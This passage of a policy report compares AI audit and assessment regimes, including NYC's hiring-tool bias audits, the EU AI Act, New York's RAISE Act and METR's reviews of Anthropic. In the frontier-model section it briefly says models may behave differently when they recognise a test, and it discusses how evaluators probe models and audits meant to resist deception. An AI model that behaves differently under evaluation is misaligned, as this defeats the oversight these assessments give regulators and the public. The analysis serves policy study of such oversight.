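The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for the audit firm DCI Consulting, gives a second detailed account. DCI gains business if employers fear inspection, and DLA Piper, a law firm, also sells compliance advice, but the two accounts agree on the main findings.

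DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The instructions on DCWP's website were also unclear.

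Applicants rarely know that they have anything to complain about, so better call handling would not have produced many more complaints. If an employer breaks the law by giving no notice, its applicants don't know that it used a hiring tool. Even applicants who suspect that software rejected them cannot know how much weight the recruiter gave its score.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies using public evidence and found at least 17 potential breaches. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. No tribunal has ruled on the potential breaches, and several may involve the same company. Even so, it is hard to explain so large a gap by differences in judgement. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for these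 reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office on possible violations.

Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had found the 32 companies, all of which had published audits. The 17 potential breaches therefore come from companies that had made some effort to comply. Neither review could detect an employer that used a tool and published no audit, which is the most basic breach of the law.

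### DCWP's reply

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, since the agency had hardly looked for such evidence. The second is more convincing. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, had already told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources for it. She described an "education-first approach" and said that few people had complained.

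According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints, more help from the technology office, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to:

- research why it receives so few complaints;
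- set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has reported;
- fully investigate the potential breaches that the Comptroller had found.

DCWP left open whether it would review some of the potential breaches, and this may be the recommendation it accepted in part. The recommendations it accepted should lead it to handle the next complaint much better and read published audits more carefully. The second refusal matters most because an employer that publishes nothing, and whose applicants do not complain, would still face little risk of enforcement.

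### A more active DCWP in 2026

The administration behind the refusals has since left office. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani in early 2026. WilmerHale reports that the mayor has increased the agency's budget and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division will help it run data-dependent investigations. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

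DCWP therefore has less reason to cite a lack of funding than it did in 2025. But WilmerHale's list of the agency's recent priorities consists mostly of consumer issues, such as hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The list includes algorithmic decision-making, but that covers much more than hiring. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public.

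DCWP's official page showed no 2026 amendment to the city's rules on hiring tools as of late August, although some websites claim there was one. The page still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists planned changes to consumer protection rules on subjects such as junk fees, tax preparers and funeral prices, but none to the hiring rules. The agency can still add a rule during the year, but there is no sign yet of a ban on invented test data or any other fix for the flaws in published audits.

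The City Council has been more active on AI in general. On 5 October 2026 it held a hearing on the risks of AI that lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the speakers included former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control over advanced systems. In a speech the week before, Levine had set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, and Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement.

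The council considered ten bills at the hearing. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objects to them on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He criticizes their broad definitions of "AI model" and "chatbot" and their mix of civil penalties, private lawsuits, whistleblower rewards and possible criminal penalties. Judging by those objections, the package is mostly about AI products in general and may do little for bias audits.

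Two other measures are closer to hiring. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city to study how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Hoodline reports that a bill from May would create an AI office, which would have its own complaint portal and could recommend enforcement to other agencies. The portal would help with misrouted complaints, but it would not tell applicants which employers use a tool. A public register of the tools employers use, including those they consider exempt, would do more.

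WilmerHale also describes the UNCAP Act, introduced on 12 November, which would let DCWP challenge unconscionable business practices without first writing a rule against them. The bill would protect consumers, so it would probably not help job applicants, who are not buying anything from the employer.

### Lawsuits against employers and vendors

Local Law 144 does not give applicants a right to sue over a missing audit, but those who believe a tool discriminated against them can still sue under other laws, whether or not DCWP acts.

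The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday answered that its customers make the hiring decisions.

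In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that employers may have delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software, which could make Workday their "agent" and directly liable under discrimination law. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim go forward as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. She did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate.

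The agency theory matters because Local Law 144 puts no duty on vendors. If the theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable for the effect of one model across thousands of employers, and that liability could far exceed the city's penalties. Evidence from many employers would also show a pattern that no single employer's records could. But the case had taken more than two years to reach a provisional decision on who could join it, and lawsuits are too slow and expensive to replace routine inspection.

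In the EU, a rejected job applicant can sue under national anti-discrimination laws, and the defendant is usually the employer. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else and on what criteria, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 86 will give people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation may help an applicant start a case, but it will not provide figures on how other applicants fared.

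### A published audit as evidence

A New York City audit, which the employer pays for, provides selection rates by race and sex. Once the employer publishes these rates, a plaintiff can use them to help establish the first step of a disparate-impact case.

A ratio above four fifths can still help a plaintiff in court. In the earlier example, a tool selected 250 of 500 applicants in one group and 126 of 300 in another, a ratio of 0.84. US courts often ask how many standard deviations separate the result from the one expected by chance, and treat more than two or three as suspicious. Here the difference is 8 percentage points and its standard error is about 3.6 points, so the result is about 2.2 standard deviations from equality.

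An employer that is sued can dispute the audit's figures because the data was pooled or applicants were missing, and it can defend a real gap as a business necessity. But a published audit may be enough to justify a lawsuit, and the plaintiff can then ask the court to order the employer to hand over its own records.

The city's audits would not have helped with the collective claim in *Mobley*, which concerns age discrimination, because the city does not require auditors to test for age bias.

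Wright and colleagues argue that this risk gives employers a strong reason to remain ignorant. An employer that does the audit may find a problem and must then publish it, and no federal rule protects it from liability for what it discloses. An employer that skips the audit risks a city penalty that nobody seems to have paid. An employer with a doubtful tool would therefore do better financially to skip the audit.

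The city could reduce this incentive by making it riskier to skip the audit, mainly by looking for employers that have done so. It could also give employers that publish a poor result and promptly fix the tool some protection under the city's discrimination law. That protection would weaken the claims of applicants the tool had already rejected, so the city should limit it to what happens after the audit. The city could not protect an employer from a federal lawsuit.

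### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government was once likely to side with applicants in such cases. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case about hiring software, against a tutoring company whose system automatically rejected older applicants. In 2024 it filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable.

The policy changed in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the commission told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the commission's votes this December, described earlier, moved further away from disparate-impact enforcement.

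Despite the retreat, the commission still pursues intentional discrimination, such as hiring software that rejects everyone over a certain age. Ranking tools are more likely to cause unintended harm, for instance by penalising career breaks. Applicants harmed in this way can no longer rely on the commission to investigate free of charge and demand an employer's records.

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII, because neither the president nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can repeal a statute. New York City's Human Rights Law also prohibits practices with a disparate impact, and the city's Commission on Human Rights can enforce it. If the city commission worked with DCWP, it could use the published audits to decide which employers to investigate, and DCWP could use its power to demand missing ones.

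The federal government objects to disparate-impact liability on constitutional grounds. If the courts agreed and ruled that Title VII cannot require employers to avoid unequal results, the ruling might also cast doubt on state and city laws that do the same. Employers would still have to publish their audits under Local Law 144, which requires only disclosure, but the audits would be much less useful to applicants in court.

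## Independent assessment of the most capable AI models

People use the same general-purpose model to rank job applicants, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The AI Act's conformity assessment and New York City's bias audit can both cover the ranking once a vendor or employer has turned the model into a hiring tool, but neither is much help in assessing the model itself.

### Why general-purpose models fit neither design

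A conformity assessment starts from the provider's intended purpose for the system. The vendor of a ranking tool can choose a measure of accuracy because it knows what the tool is for, but "appropriate" accuracy has no clear meaning for a model with thousands of uses. A bias audit needs even more context, because a model has no selection rate until somebody uses it to select people.

These models can also cause harm while working well, for example by giving correct instructions for making a nerve agent, whereas a lift door that closes on a passenger has malfunctioned. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists the four kinds of risk that the EU's code of practice for such models singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To assess these risks, assessors have to find out what a model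 can do, including things its developer never intended.

Assessments of these models are also hard to time. Product law requires assessment before the first sale, but a developer's own staff may start using a model well before that. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A check tied to release would miss that period. A yearly audit would also have trouble keeping up. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in February 2026, an outside review of one section followed in May, and by August Anthropic had published its next report.

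### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, the provider must:

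- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

No notified body takes part, and the provider signs no declaration of conformity. These duties have applied since August 2025.

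Most large developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the part on safety and security. A company that signs it agrees to go through four steps for each model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks, which must include the four kinds above.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other information and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
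3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has already written down and justified.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The company must complete these steps before release and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. It must also review its overall safety framework at least once a year and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework. This is stricter than internal control, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

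According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the first draft of the code called for independent experts, such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, to test models before release. The final code requires independent external evaluators but allows two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, a company can do without them if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should be able to do much more than query the model, and may need access to its internal activations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

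The first exception makes sense for small updates. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that "similarly safe" depends partly on comparable results on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. If the benchmarks don't measure a new ability, a company could mistakenly treat a more dangerous model as similar to the old one. The second exception is harder to defend. A company that offers evaluators two weeks and poor access may find that no qualified evaluator accepts, and it could then release the model without them. The AI Office would have to decide whether the company had made reasonable efforts to find evaluators.

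### Why signing the code gives no presumption of conformity

Article 55 lets providers use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard will give them a presumption of conformity. The code states in its opening that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The difference is justified because a harmonised standard is supposed to contain tests that an assessor can repeat, whereas much of the code consists of broad commitments, such as using "appropriate" methods. Two companies could sign the code and do work of very different quality, so the AI Office has to look at what each of them did.

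According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission offers increased trust to companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and expects others to demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### The AI Office's power to test models

The AI Office has also been able to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to do so to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member state representatives.

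The Commission can appoint independent experts to assess a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore can't simply turn the assessors away, as it could under a purely voluntary system.

Finding experts may be the hardest part of independent assessment. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with on risk assessments, and it also gives technical assistance to the AI Office. It takes no payment from the companies, so its conflict of interest is milder than a commercial auditor's. Still, the regulator and the companies it regulates draw on the same small group of experts.

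### How New York State dropped its audit duty

New York State's law on frontier models is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. As introduced, the bill would have made large developers hire independent auditors to verify compliance and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

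New York lawmakers passed a version of the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened somewhat. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments, Senate Bill 8828, on 27 March 2026.

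The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not require developers to have an independent audit, according to MultiState. Sources disagree about when the requirement was dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit, with a published summary, among the duties in the Act signed that December. MultiState mentions the audit only in the bill as introduced. The law firm may have worked from an earlier text.

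According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final law requires all frontier developers to publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) puts the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million a year. The bill that lawmakers passed had instead covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and had allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Braidwood, who runs a compliance company, gives much lower maximum penalties for the final law.

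Much of the new text of New York's RAISE Act follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that New York's law does not go substantively further. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), agrees that the two laws now share key definitions but says other provisions differ markedly.

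| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Strictest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Receives incident reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
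| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The New York office can also write rules, which may be the most important difference. It could specify what a useful safety report must contain. It probably could not restore the audit requirement, since lawmakers considered it and left it out.

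SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it uses no third parties. California's expert working group had recommended third-party audits, and MultiState expects campaigners to keep asking for them in both states.

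### What METR found at Anthropic

So far, outsiders have been able to examine a frontier AI developer in the United States only when the developer invited them. Anthropic has invited METR several times, and METR's reviews from 2026 are the best available evidence of what voluntary assessment can achieve.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. The review led Anthropic to plan changes to its report.

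METR (2026) conducted a second kind of review before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. It had access to the model for ten business days but relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Such an editing right would be hard to defend in a compulsory audit, even if Anthropic used it only to correct mistakes.

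The largest study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. It examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI doing the research. This matters for safety because if AI speeds up AI development, abilities could advance faster than anyone can test them.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. The staff saw data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased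 models itself. The study therefore depended on the accuracy of Anthropic's records.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. One source for the estimate was a single score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks:

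| Analysis of the benchmark scores | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or researchers' assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, so it understates the estimate's uncertainty.

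METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, this guess implies that other changes, such as hiring, would alone have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old rate. This is the least certain part of the study, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

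METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. The public report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. The private one gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called a higher figure plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate but gave readers the wrong impression. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought that these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

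### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material and describe that material in general terms. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

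Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a report about the dangers of faster AI research would defeat its own purpose if it explained how to speed that research up. But the company also has a commercial interest in keeping the same information secret, and an outsider can't tell which redactions were for safety and which were to protect its lead.

Mandatory assessments also withhold evidence from the public. A notified body that certifies a face-matching system in the EU keeps the evidence confidential, and the public sees even less of its reasoning than it saw of METR's. But a market surveillance authority can demand the file, while no US regulator had a comparable right to check whether METR's redacted evidence supported its conclusions.

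Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish an unwelcome finding shortly before its planned stock market flotation. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" and set conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

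Such assessments depend on the developer's continued goodwill. Although METR does not need Anthropic's money, it relies on Anthropic for data, and a developer that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next. Developers with more to hide may never invite an assessor, so a favorable report on Anthropic is weak evidence of how the industry as a whole behaves.

### Proposals for compulsory audits

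Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels". The first is a time-limited audit, roughly equivalent to the best current practice. The fourth is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

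The levels describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the model is. An auditor at level 1 might conclude that a company's safeguards are excellent, and an auditor at level 3 that they are poor. Such a label would have helped readers of METR's study, because METR had deep access to some records but no access to the unreleased models.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments license private regulators and require developers to hire one. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways to achieve them. This could give a government access to expertise it would struggle to employ itself. But developers would choose their own regulator, so they could look for a lenient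 one, as employers can with bias auditors. The government would need to withdraw licences from regulators that perform poorly, and it might not identify them until after an accident.

### Can anyone certify that a model is safe?

The main objection to compulsory audits is that nobody knows how to test a frontier model well enough. Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's most concrete tests have begun to "saturate", meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer register improvements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises a better-known measure, METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Of the 170 tasks behind the version it examined, 66 were single steps that take a person no more than 30 seconds, and only seven came from a set of complex AI research tasks.

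Even excellent tests would leave a gap. Suppose an assessor sends a model *n* requests for help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses them all. If the model actually fails with probability *p* on each request, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 10,000 refusals, the assessor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people then make a million similar requests, as many as 300 could still succeed. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test, whereas a determined attacker will look for the kind of request that the assessor did not think of.

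Tests of ability have a related weakness. They can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to, because someone with better tools or instructions might get it to succeed where the assessor did not. A model may also behave differently when it can recognise a test, a problem that Anthropic expects its evaluators to understand.

These are good reasons not to certify a model as safe, but much weaker reasons not to audit. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, followed its own framework, and published figures that match its private ones. METR did some of this with a handful of people in eleven weeks. Customers and politicians may mistake a narrow audit for general approval, so the audit report should state what the auditor could not examine.

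The objection affects the three main proposals in the US Congress to different degrees. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to stop a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. None has become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most exposed to the limits of testing, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official would have to decide each time whether the evidence was good enough, even though the tests cannot show that a model is safe. The official could refuse nearly everything or approve whatever passes the available tests, and commercial pressure would favour approval. Requiring approval could still be worthwhile if it depended on things an official can verify,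 such as the model's security against theft.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. This avoids writing immature tests into law, but it leaves assessors little to check a company against except its own promises. The regulator's power to stop a model would matter most when an evaluation found a clear danger, which is the kind of result current tests are best at producing.

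The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to address the weaknesses of METR's study. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, so their access would not depend on an invitation, and it would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, its models would by then have progressed as much as they would have in about three years at the old rate.

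## What other states and countries have required

Few places have fully copied the EU's conformity assessment or New York City's bias audit. Vietnam's rules come closest to the EU's. South Korea made certification voluntary, and Brazil's bill has not passed the lower house. Colorado, California, Illinois and Connecticut regulate automated decisions in hiring, but none requires a yearly independent audit.

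The table lists assessments and filings tied to a system's launch first, then audit bills, then laws that rely on notice, self-assessment or liability, and finally voluntary schemes.

| Law or scheme, and status in December 2026 | Who assesses | Against what | When | Results published? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law (in force, with deadlines in 2027 for older systems) | Provider, or an outside body for six listed systems | Duties on risk, data, records and human oversight | Before use and after significant changes | Yes, in a form the government decides | Fines left to a decree, plus liability for damage |
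| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force, most fines deferred) | Operator, or a certifier if it chooses | Safety, trustworthiness and effects on rights | Before launch, if at all | No duty to publish an assessment | Up to 30 million won |
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 (before the lower house) | Developer or deployer | Risks to fundamental rights | Before a high-risk system goes on the market | Conclusions only | Up to 50 million reais per breach |
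| China's filing rules (in force) | Provider, then the regulator | Security and content rules | Before launch for public chatbots | Basic details | Fines and suspension |
| New Jersey and New York State bills (not law) | Usually an independent auditor | Unequal outcomes | Usually every year | Summary, in some bills | Civil penalties |
| Colorado's replacement law (from January 2027) | Nobody | No test required | Notice before a decision, explanation after a refusal | No | Penalties sought by the attorney general |
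| California's civil rights rules (in force) | Employer, if it chooses | Discrimination law | Any time | No | Discrimination claims |
| California's privacy rules (in force, being phased in) | The business itself | Privacy risks weighed against benefits | Before new uses, then every three years | No | Fines per violation |
| Illinois's HB 3773 (in force) | Nobody | Discriminatory effect, if someone complains | Notice when AI is used | No | Discrimination claims |
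| Connecticut's SB 5 (hiring rules from October 2027) | Employer, if it chooses | Discrimination law | Notice when a tool is used | No | Discrimination claims, among others |
| British assurance market and Singapore's AI Verify (voluntary) | Whoever the company chooses | Criteria the company chooses or adopts | Any time | If the company agrees | None |

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It borrows many concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to a law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026). The similarity is clear in LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025). Providers classify their own systems, and a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use and after any significant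 change. For some high-risk systems only a registered or recognised outside body can do the assessment, while for the rest the provider may do it itself or hire such a body.

The assessor checks the system against Article 14, which covers risk management, data, documentation, logs and human oversight. Unlike the EU's rules, the article does not require an appropriate level of accuracy, although the law elsewhere makes firms responsible for reliability.

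Vietnam's Prime Minister decides which systems are high-risk. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names 46 systems in six sectors, 31 of them in transport. The list took effect on 15 August, as the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) confirms. The high-risk duties apply only to systems on the list, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

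Six of the 46 need outside certification. Four of these automate government decisions on ethnic or religious affairs, such as stopping someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud. The other two are a robot that treats patients without a professional confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases. Providers may assess the other 40 themselves, including software that clears aircraft for take-off without a controller's approval, though aviation law may require separate checks. The EU does nearly the reverse, using outside assessors mainly for regulated products and biometrics and letting the makers of tools that decide on public benefits assess themselves.

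Many entries on Vietnam's high-risk list apply only if no person reviews the output. For example, an AI system that decides on loans is high-risk only if it makes the final decision without a credit officer's approval and the loan exceeds a threshold set by the central bank. Under the EU's AI Act, having a human reviewer does not change whether a use is listed. Vietnam's approach gives firms a reason to keep people involved, but it also lets a bank avoid the assessment by having an officer approve a hundred decisions an hour.

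Hiring tools are not on the list, so the CV-ranking tool that the Toronto vendor has to assess before selling it in France would need no conformity assessment in Vietnam.

Vietnam is stricter than the EU on older systems, most of which the EU exempts until their design changes significantly. Vietnam requires listed systems already in operation to comply before 1 March 2027, or before 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. It also makes the deployer compensate people harmed by a high-risk system, even if everyone followed the rules. The deployer can recover the money from the provider if their contract allows it. The law's text makes the deployer liable first, although Tilleke & Gibbins describe the rule as strict liability for compliant providers.

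It is doubtful that firms can meet these dates, because in June the methods for conformity assessment and the portal for notifying the ministry were still missing, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The EU postponed its rules when it had a similar problem. The fines are also unsettled. An early draft of the law tied them to revenue, as the AI Act does, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but the final text lets the government set them. A draft decree for the digital technology industry would cap fines for organisations at 200 million dong (less than $8,000), according to index.vn, but it is unclear whether that decree will cover violations of the AI law.

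### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk systems and includes tools for hiring and loan decisions. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that the Act regulates high-performance models separately, so one system can fall under both sets of rules.

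An operator that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry. The ministry normally answers within 30 days and can extend that period once, by another 30 days. EU providers have no such procedure and must rely on guidelines and their own judgement.

The Korean Act does not make certification a condition of sale. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification" in the official translation (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Operators of high-impact AI must try to get certified and to carry out an impact assessment, and public bodies should give priority to products that have been through these checks. A vendor that sells hiring tools only to private companies therefore has much less reason to pay for certification than one that sells to ministries.

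The Act imposes binding duties on high-impact AI, such as risk management and human oversight. But Chambers, a legal publisher, lists only three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. An operator that neglects risk management can therefore be fined only if it disobeys the ministry's order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry is also holding off on most investigations and fines for at least a year, and *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the ministry may extend this period.

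According to the law firm Daeryun, a company that complies with certain South Korean sector laws, such as those on digital medical products or credit information, counts as complying with the matching duties in the AI Basic Act. South Korea kept this useful feature of the EU system.

### Brazil

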